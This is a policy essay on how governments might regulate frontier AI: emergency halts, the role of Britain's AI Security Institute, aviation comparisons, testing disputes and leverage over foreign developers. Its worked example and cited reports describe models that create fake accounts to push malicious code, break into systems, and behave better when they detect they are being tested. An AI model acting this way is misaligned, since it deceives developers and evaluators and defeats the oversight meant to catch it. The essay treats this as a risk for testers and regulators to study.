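American aviation law has a useful procedure for quick appeals. When the aviation regulator suspends an airline's certificate, citing an emergency, the airline has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether the emergency exists. The board must rule on this within five days and decide the full appeal within 60.

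An AI regulator could follow much the same timetable. Its head would sign the halt order on written advice from at least two technical staff, and the order would take effect at once. A judge with access to secret evidence would review it within five days, and the order would expire after fourteen days unless the judge extended it. If the regulator had acted without reasonable evidence, it would have to compensate the developer. It should not have to pay for every mistaken halt, because officials would then hesitate in cases where a 1% chance of disaster justifies acting.

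The judge would also protect against political misuse. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and threatens constitutionally protected expression. Without a judge, a president could call a model dangerous because of what it writes about him. The statute should forbid orders based on a model's lawful opinions and require the regulator to publish its reasons as soon as it safely can. It should also leave the decision to the regulator's head, whom ministers could ask, but not instruct, to act.

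Developers and the regulator should practise a shutdown at least once a year. A drill would show how long it takes to stop every running copy of a model, whether the staff on duty know who can give the order, and which customers need a replacement before the service goes down. Drills won't help once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone who downloaded them can keep running a copy. If a developer plans to publish the weights, the regulator has to impose any restriction before release.

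## Should the national AI safety institute be the regulator?

A regulator needs technical evidence to order a halt to a model, and the British and American governments already employ people who can produce it. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, test frontier models before release, but neither can make a developer hand over a model or delay a launch. A government that wants a regulator for a code of conduct must therefore either give its institute those powers or create a separate body.

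### What the two institutes do

AISI is a research organisation inside a government department. It tests leading models before and after release, and developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit this testing with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests.

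All of this depends on developers' goodwill, and in September 2026 AISI lost some of its access. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had not given AISI Mythos 5.1 to test, the first time the company had left it out of pre-release evaluations. Two weeks later it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. An official's explanation was "Because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

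The White House dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two news reports, but AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 for at least two weeks when the first report appeared.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of a Commerce Department standards agency that has no regulatory powers. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on reducing risks. These agreements are voluntary, like AISI's. In June 2025 the department renamed the institute and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing.

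The American government has used other powers when it has wanted to stop a model. Its intervention in June 2026 took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin 2026). The United States therefore already separates testing models from deciding whether to restrict them, but it has no published procedure connecting the two. That separation may be weakening, given the reports in November that CAISI's staff were answering informally to a White House office.

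### Three designs

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, wants to turn AISI into the regulator. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require developers to have a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Large data centres would need a second kind of licence, and companies that build applications on a licensed model would need a third. An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a developer to shut a model down.

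This design gives the power to act to the agency whose staff understand the evidence, so nobody has to explain a test result to another agency before a dangerous launch. But ControlAI would also ban AI systems from improving other AI systems, and developers already use AI to build their next models. AISI would therefore have to start its work as a regulator by confronting every company whose cooperation it now relies on. Parliament could give AISI powers without adopting ControlAI's rules.

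ControlAI argues that the government has already promised to make AISI a statutory body. Parliament could do that without letting AISI punish anyone. The Tony Blair Institute wants AISI to become independent of its department but not a regulator, because regulating "would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body". It wants AISI to develop tests, promote international standards and support outside assessments of developers.

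A separate regulator could take the enforcement role and use AISI's expertise. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* reports a proposal for a dedicated British regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identified harm. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a new oversight body "with teeth" that would cover the whole AI supply chain.

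The most detailed British case for new powers came on 18 November, in the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including a lack of legal powers to access models, independent checks on developers' safety claims, and power to restrict or halt a model. It observes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

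The committee also wants to protect and strengthen the voluntary cooperation and talent that have made AISI's work possible. It would leave decisions about acceptable risk to the government, which is accountable to Parliament. A separate regulator fits those aims better than a converted AISI, because AISI could keep working with developers while another body used the new powers.

The government has not accepted the case for those powers. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, set out four principles, called "guardrails" in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). One is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. He told MPs that these experts could work inside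 the companies (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, welcomed the principles as an echo of its report but asked whether developers would go along with them. Burnham replied that some developers had told him intervention was needed.

He offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluation but did not propose a power to require it. Governments normally reply to a select committee within two months, so a formal response is due around mid-January 2027.

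The European AI Office combines both jobs, since it can evaluate a model and the Commission can fine the developer. Under ControlAI's plan, AISI could lose the reputation as a neutral scientific partner that it has spent three years building. The AI Office had no such reputation to lose, because the EU created it as a regulator and then hired testers.

A converted AISI would also have to judge its own advice. If its researchers helped a company design a safeguard that later failed, AISI would have to decide whether the company had been negligent. Burnham's plan for AISI to publish details of new international standards would add to this conflict, because AISI would be writing standards as well as advising on them and enforcing them. The AI Office has less of this problem because outside experts wrote its code.

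### Do developers tell more to a body that cannot punish them?

The argument for keeping AISI out of enforcement is that developers share more with a scientific partner they don't fear. There is some evidence for this. Developers have let AISI test unreleased models without any legal duty to, and Anthropic gave unusually sensitive data to METR, an evaluator that also has no powers. The EU's experience is less clear, since the AI Office had to send formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic even though both were cooperating.

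The opposing argument is that developers can refuse to cooperate with an institute that has no powers. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, adds that AISI would have no power to respond even if it identified a serious risk. It could advise the developer to fix the problem, but the developer could launch anyway.

September's interruption is evidence for this side, though the refusal was unusual. Anthropic appears to have withheld Mythos 5.1 because its own government wanted to see new models first, not because it feared what AISI would do with the results. Staying out of enforcement did not protect AISI's access, but a legal power might not have secured the model either, since Anthropic would have faced contradictory demands from two governments.

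Both arguments also omit the rules on what AISI must report to a separate regulator, which mostly determine how much of developers' candour the separation can preserve. If AISI passes on everything, a sensible company lawyer will treat its testers as the regulator's inspectors. If it passes on nothing, the regulator may not learn of a dangerous model until the press reports it.

### What aviation shows

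Aviation has separated investigation from regulation for decades. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes and enforces the rules. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, partly because an investigation may have to criticise the regulator. Britain also separates its Air Accidents Investigation Branch from the Civil Aviation Authority. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

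Courts have protected some of what people tell these investigators. After a jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015 and killed eleven people, Sussex police asked for the investigators' evidence. The High Court let the police have the cockpit footage but not the pilot's statements to the investigators.

The NTSB also lets manufacturers and airlines join its investigations, because their engineers know the aircraft best, but it excludes lawyers and insurers. An AI institute could adopt both rules when it examines a surprising test result with a developer.

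If the institute is separate from the regulator, the regulator can ignore its good advice. After a fire on an American Airlines flight in 1988, the NTSB recommended smoke detectors and fire suppression in a common type of sealed cargo hold. The FAA declined to require them, largely because of the cost. In 1996 a fire in such a hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 and killed all 110 people on board, and the NTSB named the FAA's inaction as a contributing cause. Since the 1970s, federal law has required the Transportation Department to answer the board's recommendations within 90 days, but the department can refuse to adopt them.

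Aviation supports only part of the case for leaving AISI as it is. Like AISI, accident investigators can't fine the companies they examine, but they have a legal right to enter an airline's premises, demand its records and question its staff. AISI has no legal right to evidence from AI developers.

The comparison also fails on timing. An accident investigator starts work after a crash, when nobody disputes that something went wrong, and usually has a year or more to explain it. Pre-release testers have to predict what a model might do before it has hurt anyone, a few days before the company wants to sell it. In aviation, the regulator, the FAA, decides which tests a new type of aircraft must pass before it carries passengers, although the manufacturer carries out most of them. That arrangement is closer to the European AI Office than to a separate institute.

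The treatment of candid explanations carries over best. It would be reasonable to give AISI a right of access like an investigator's and leave every decision about release and punishment to a separate regulator.

### A working division

The rules below would put that into practice for a code under which developers file test plans, each listing the results at which the developer will stop. The time limits are suggestions.

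| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who requests a test? | The regulator, for every model above the notification threshold; the institute can propose others |
| Who runs it? | The institute, by agreement with the developer if possible; if the developer refuses, the regulator orders access |
| What must the institute pass on? | Within 24 hours: a result past the stopping point, a refusal of access, or evidence of a false statement. After three days: evidence of a broken promise, if the company has not reported it itself |
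| What stays confidential? | From the regulator: milder results and engineers' explanations. From the developer: the institute's secret test questions |
| Who settles a disagreement? | The two sides repeat the test together within a week; if they still disagree, the regulator decides on release and a tribunal hears any appeal |

The confidentiality rule should protect what a company's staff tell AISI, but not the underlying facts. If an engineer tells AISI that she had doubts about a safeguard, AISI would not repeat the conversation, but the regulator could still demand the company's logs and reach the same conclusion from them.

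A harder case is when an engineer mentions to AISI's staff that the company skipped a promised test. Keeping quiet would make the staff complicit in a breach, but reporting it at once would discourage engineers from speaking openly. AISI would give the company three days to tell the regulator itself, and report the breach if it didn't. Some engineers would still become more guarded, but that is better than risking that a government body knows about a breach and the regulator doesn't.

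### One worrying result

Suppose a developer plans to launch a new model in three weeks. Under its test plan, if the model attacks outside systems without permission in more than 1% of its runs as an agent, the developer will give nobody else access until the model's safeguards work.

On the sixth day, AISI's testers find that in 3 of 40 runs the model invents fake accounts to persuade a programmer to accept malicious code. The company has seen nothing like it in 200 runs of its own. Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts in this way on a real developer during an AISI evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

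Bad luck can't explain the difference. If the model misbehaved in 7.5% of runs in both tests, the company would have had about a one in six million chance (0.925²⁰⁰) of seeing no misbehavior in 200 runs. The two tests must differ in some way that affects the model's behavior.

AISI reports the bad result to the company the same day and to the regulator within 24 hours. The regulator doesn't open a case, because a developer that stops after a bad result has complied with the code. The regulator does confirm in writing that the company may not give the model to anyone else for now.

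Engineers from both sides then repeat the two tests together. The model misbehaves in 5 of 100 runs of AISI's test and in none of the company's. In many of the company's runs, the model's output includes a comment that it is probably in a test. The company thinks its own test is fairer and that its training has worked. AISI thinks the model behaved well because it detected that it was being watched. A rerun therefore won't always settle the argument. XenoSpectrum reports that the real AISI and Anthropic have disagreed in a similar way about why newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5.

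The company adds a monitor that blocks suspicious actions, and AISI tries the model another 400 times. Two attacks get through, a rate of 0.5%, and the company says it has met its limit. But two cases are too few to measure the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be as high as 1.8%. If attacks kept getting through at the same rate, AISI would need about 1,600 runs in total to be reasonably sure that the true rate was below 1%. At 400 runs a week, that would take another three weeks, but the launch is in two days.

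By this point AISI and the company agree on the data but disagree about how sure they need to be. AISI's scientists have no special authority on that question, and the company has an obvious interest in the answer. The regulator therefore has to decide, using a standard of certainty that Parliament or ministers have set in advance for all developers. It might let existing testers keep using the model, with the monitor switched on, and delay the public launch until AISI finishes. The company could appeal, and the regulator would publish its reasons without describing how the attacks worked.

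If the company launched anyway, it would break the code, and the regulator would apply the enforcement ladder. AISI would supply its test records but take no part in choosing the penalty.

Under ControlAI's design, the same organisation would have run the tests and made the final decision, probably a day or two faster. But the company would have had less reason to let its engineers speak freely during the rerun, which explained the original difference. Under the current arrangement, AISI would have sent its advice and the company could have launched on schedule.

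### Who would do the testing?

A separate regulator would recruit from the same small group of specialists as AISI, and both would compete with developers that pay far more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff "its most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them. Two government bodies bidding for the same testers would be a poor use of public money.

If AISI ran the tests, the regulator could do without most of these people. In the illustrative inspection plan for five developers, repeating tests took about two of the 34 people. That is a small saving, but those two would be among the hardest to hire. The regulator would still need a few people who could question AISI's methods, since otherwise it would have to accept whatever AISI concluded.

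AISI's workload would grow. If five developers each had four releases a year, AISI would need to run twenty pre-release tests a year. Four people spending three weeks on each test would use 240 staff-weeks, the equivalent of between five and six full-time testers. Staff could not spend that time on research, and some researchers might leave if the job became routine inspection. Capping the share of AISI's time that the regulator can claim would protect the research, with outside evaluators doing the remaining tests. Developers' fees could pay for the extra testers, as long as the money went through the regulator and not directly to AISI.

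The Budget of November 2026 provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI may receive only part of this, and more money won't quickly produce more specialists. Secondments would help. AISI's testers could spend a year at the regulator and then return, but they should not work on a case against a company they had recently advised.

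Developers complain that too many bodies ask them for the same thing. A single launch could bring requests from AISI, CAISI, the AI Office, the company's external auditor and perhaps the industry's planned standards body. Each group of testers needs secure access to the model and engineers to answer its questions, and every extra copy or login increases the risk that the model will be stolen.

Shared terms would reduce some of this work. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that everyone use the same three levels of access. With black-box access, testers can only put questions to the model and read its answers. With white-box access, they can examine its internal workings, and grey-box access is in between. A developer could then prepare one secure arrangement for each level and offer it to every authorised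 tester.

The regulator could also follow an "ask once" rule, which would require it to check whether AISI or a trusted foreign institute already had the information before asking the developer. Joint tests save more time. In 2024 AISI and its American counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before its release, so the company dealt with one exercise.

Some duplication is worth keeping. In the example above, AISI found the problem only because it repeated, in a different way, a test the company had already passed. The rule should therefore cover documents, explanations and security arrangements, but testers should remain free to run a second experiment on a dangerous capability.

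## Can a national regulator hold foreign developers to a code?

Nearly every company a British regulator would want to supervise is foreign. All six signatories of the Joint Commitment are American, and most of the other leading developers are Chinese. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner is in California. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, points out that Britain has no domestic developer of general-purpose models and depends on access to American and Chinese ones. Canada and Australia have much the same problem. Even with good rules for testing models, a regulator in a country like these needs leverage over companies that could otherwise ignore it.

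### What gives a regulator a hold

| Hold, strongest first | What it lets the regulator do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | Keep a company's models from local customers | The country loses the models too |
| Offices and staff | Question people, demand records, collect fines | The company can move them |
| Public contracts | Refuse to buy from companies outside the code | Small next to the company's worldwide sales |
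| Data centres | Inspect or switch off the computers in them | The company can usually serve the country from abroad |

Control over market access gives a national regulator strong leverage over a foreign developer only if the developer wants that market, as two Italian cases show. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. In January 2025 the authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data too, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores.

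A regulator can question staff and seize assets at a foreign developer's local office, but the company can close that office. X did this in Brazil in August 2024, after a Supreme Court judge threatened to arrest its legal representative. The judge then had the site blocked, and X returned in October after paying its fines and naming a new representative. The EU guards against such departures by requiring most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, who must give the AI Office technical documentation on request. Britain is better placed than most mid-sized countries because OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London.

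Data centres are the last possible source of leverage over foreign developers, although they attract the most dramatic proposals. An amendment proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel would have let ministers shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, in an emergency. Computer Weekly reported that 11 MPs supported the idea and the government had not endorsed it. According to Travers Smith's guide, *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, the bill Sobel wanted to amend covers data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten if a company runs the centre only for itself. Any site that trained frontier models would easily qualify. But shutting a British data centre would not stop copies of the model running in Texas, and it might cut off unrelated customers. A regulator would have much more leverage over a developer that trained its models in Britain.

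### Why a mid-sized market may get only a later launch

The developer in the earlier example has $20 billion in revenue and would gain $200 million by skipping a test and launching early. If 4% of its revenue, or $800 million a year, came from a country that refuses to admit untested models, it would have two options. It could run the test before launching anywhere and forgo the $200 million, or it could launch everywhere else first and enter this country after finishing the test. If its gains are proportional to its sales, the second option would cost it only about $8 million.

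The second choice protects the country's customers from buying an untested model, but a model released only in other countries can still harm them. For example, OpenAI's agent did not need to be released in Australia to break into the Medicare portal.

A regulator could close this gap by refusing any model that the developer had released anywhere in the world before completing its promised tests. Medicines regulators do something similar when they inspect foreign factories and block imports from those that fail. The developer would then have to compare the $200 million with its profit in the country. Running the test would be worthwhile if its profit margin on $800 million in local revenue were more than 25%. If three countries of the same size set the same condition, a margin of about 8% would be enough. Many developers still lose money, so they would think more about what those customers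 might be worth in future, but a group of countries would still have more influence than one.

### Britain's clause on AI suppliers

The British government has tried to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to reach foreign developers through their British customers. The bill updates the cybersecurity rules for essential services such as energy, water and health care. The Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). It was still unclear at that point whether the bill covered AI models. A paper published by UK Parliament shows that two peers, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, proposed an amendment to find out whether the bill's term "relevant digital service" included AI models.

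In August the UK government proposed a power to ban suppliers on national security grounds. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, explains that a senior minister could order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a vendor or to remove equipment already installed. The power adapts one that Britain used against Huawei's equipment in its 5G networks. Ministers would have to name the company that received the order but not the vendor, and would have no duty to send the vendor a copy. A ban would hurt a foreign developer, but the secrecy makes it a poor way to enforce a code. A developer can't correct a breach it hasn't been told about, and its rivals wouldn't see that the breach had led to a ban.

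Ministers were also exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, as Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that Britain could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks. The same day, the Cabinet Office promised in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) to explore using the bill against loss of control and to look at how companies should report near misses.

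The government tabled its clause a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith describes broader government powers to inspect AI companies, test their platforms, require developers to test their models, and penalise those that do not comply. The two accounts are compatible, because properly investigating an incident inside a developer requires access to that developer.

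Smith says the powers would reach AI companies anywhere in the world, but the mechanism she describes is narrower. If a British energy company or data centre used a model, the bill could cover its developer as a critical supplier, wherever the developer was based. A foreign developer with no such customers would probably not be covered, even if one of its AI agents broke into a British hospital's computers during a test. The clause would also do little to enforce promises unrelated to cybersecurity, such as to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

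As introduced, the bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for the most serious breaches, slightly more than the EU's limit for general-purpose models. But the clause would need secondary legislation, which the government would write after consulting industry. According to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), Carla Baker of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks said that compulsory incident reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the rules defined "frontier" and "incident". She also wanted companies to monitor their agents while they run.

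Smith's main criticism is that such broad powers received very little scrutiny. The government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, which the Lords were due to debate on 26 October. The Commons had finished with the bill four months earlier, and the Lords committee that examined it had held its last listed sitting on 3 September. The criticism is strong, because a clause that leaves so much to ministers needs more scrutiny than a detailed one. MPs must still agree to any change the Lords make before the bill can become law. In mid-November, the Commons business committee still listed the lack of legal powers to access models as a gap.

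Smith also worries that Britain will get new models later. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI regulator, so its 7% must have other causes, such as other laws or commercial decisions. The extra four percentage points in the EU may partly reflect the AI Act, but the EU also has stricter rules on data and competition. These figures suggest that regulation might delay a few more releases, not that a country would lose access to new models altogether.

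Even a short delay could do harm. Smith cites a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. Someone discovered the flaw in October with OpenAI's tools. If attackers abroad had a stronger model for a month before British companies did, they could find such flaws first. A regulator could reduce this risk by letting approved security teams use a model while it was still being tested.

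### Models that anyone can download

Control over market access gives a regulator much less leverage over a developer that publishes its model's weights, because a fine or ban does not delete the copies that people have downloaded. DeepSeek's app left the Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the weights of its main models. A foreign company that gives its model away may also have no local revenue to lose.

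The regulator can still control which local organisations use the model. It could bar hospitals and power companies from running an open model unless they had evidence that it passed certain tests. It could also bar cloud companies from offering the model. Ministers might also be able to use the proposed power over suppliers to have the model removed from critical services. This would be the closest thing to a recall, but it would not remove the copies criminals already have.

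According to Smith, the October clause could also cover the developer of an open-weight model if a British energy company built on it. That would be hard to enforce, because the developer may have no contract with the energy company and may not know that it exists. It would be more practical to require the energy company to test any model it downloads.

A code can do more before a model's weights are public. Signatories could promise to give regulators in every participating country, say, 60 days' notice before publishing the weights. If a developer has not signed the code and sells nothing in a country, that country's government can only prepare for what the developer's model might do. Britain has begun preparing by using frontier AI to find weaknesses in its own systems. The Cabinet Office credits two pilots with helping to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities. Muncaster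 reports that a central monitoring service has helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to 8.

### Who checks an international code?

The G7 group of large democracies published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, as part of its Hiroshima Process. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a reporting framework for the code. Any organisation that develops advanced AI can voluntarily answer a questionnaire on seven subjects, including how it identifies risks, secures its models and handles incidents. The OECD publishes the answers and expects companies to update them every year.

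Twenty organisations took part in the first round in April 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. Several participants, such as Japanese telecommunications companies, were not frontier developers.

Nobody verifies the answers developers give the OECD, which does not inspect test logs or question staff. Many of the questions ask about a company's general approach, so a developer could truthfully describe its method for assessing risks without revealing that it had skipped that method for its latest model. The framework is more useful for comparing companies, because they all answer the same questions in one public place. The reports on the Seoul commitments have no common format.

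At little cost, a national regulator could require every developer that sells in its market to send it the same answers they give the OECD, penalize false ones, and check a few against the company's records each year. Developers would have little extra paperwork, and the OECD would not have to take on enforcement.

Finland and Norway are leading an initiative for an international body to monitor advanced AI, but the United States objects. The objection matters because the leading American developers keep most of their records, staff and unreleased models in the United States. In September the White House interrupted AISI's access to new models merely by asking two companies to wait.

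An international monitor could do useful work without American support. It could collect incident reports from its member countries and notice that the same model was involved in attacks on a Norwegian bank and a British hospital. It could test models already on sale, and examine open-weight models, including Chinese ones, without anyone's permission. But it could not find out whether OpenAI had shortened a test before a release. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common template for such proposals, has the same weakness. It inspects nuclear sites under agreements with governments, and North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002.

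### Accepting another regulator's audit

A regulator that can't audit a foreign developer could rely on one that can. Under mutual recognition, each of two regulators accepts the other's audits instead of repeating them. The United States and the EU do this for inspections of medicine factories. The American regulator first assessed the inspectors of each EU country, which took until July 2019, more than two years after the two sides agreed on the current terms.

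Sharing this work between countries could save a lot of staff time. In the illustrative inspection plan for five developers, repeating some of the developers' tests took 100 staff-weeks a year. If five countries each did this separately, they would use 500 staff-weeks. If one country did the work and another repeated a fifth of it as a check, the total would be 120, and each developer would have to give far fewer testers access to its models.

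Aviation regulators outside the United States relied heavily on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the American regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. Two crashes of the aircraft, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. European regulators then did their own review before letting it fly again. An AI regulator that accepted a foreign audit would similarly need to know how much of the checking the developer had done.

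Developers might also choose the most lenient authority. Under the EU's data protection law, a company that operates in several countries deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its main EU base. Many American technology companies have theirs in Ireland, and critics have long accused the Irish regulator of being slow and lenient. Low taxes explain much of Ireland's appeal, so the companies' presence there is not clear evidence that they wanted a weak regulator. But when the Irish regulator proposed fining WhatsApp €30–50 million in December 2020, regulators in other EU countries objected. The European board that settles such disputes told the Irish regulator to reconsider the amount, and the final fine, in 2021, was €225 million.

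For frontier AI, regulators could avoid much of this problem by sharing evidence but making their own decisions. A British regulator could accept another authority's test results and still decide whether they justified a release in Britain. The regulators, not the developer, would choose which of them led each audit. They would accept audits only from an authority with a legal right of access, which would rule out an industry body such as SAFA as currently planned.

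That condition leaves few partners. The obvious one is the AI Office, which already has powers over most of the same American developers. British law may limit the choice further. Telecompaper reports that the government also wants to restrict international information sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). British officials could then share what they learned with the EU, but not with Japan or South Korea, although those countries helped write two of the main international codes.
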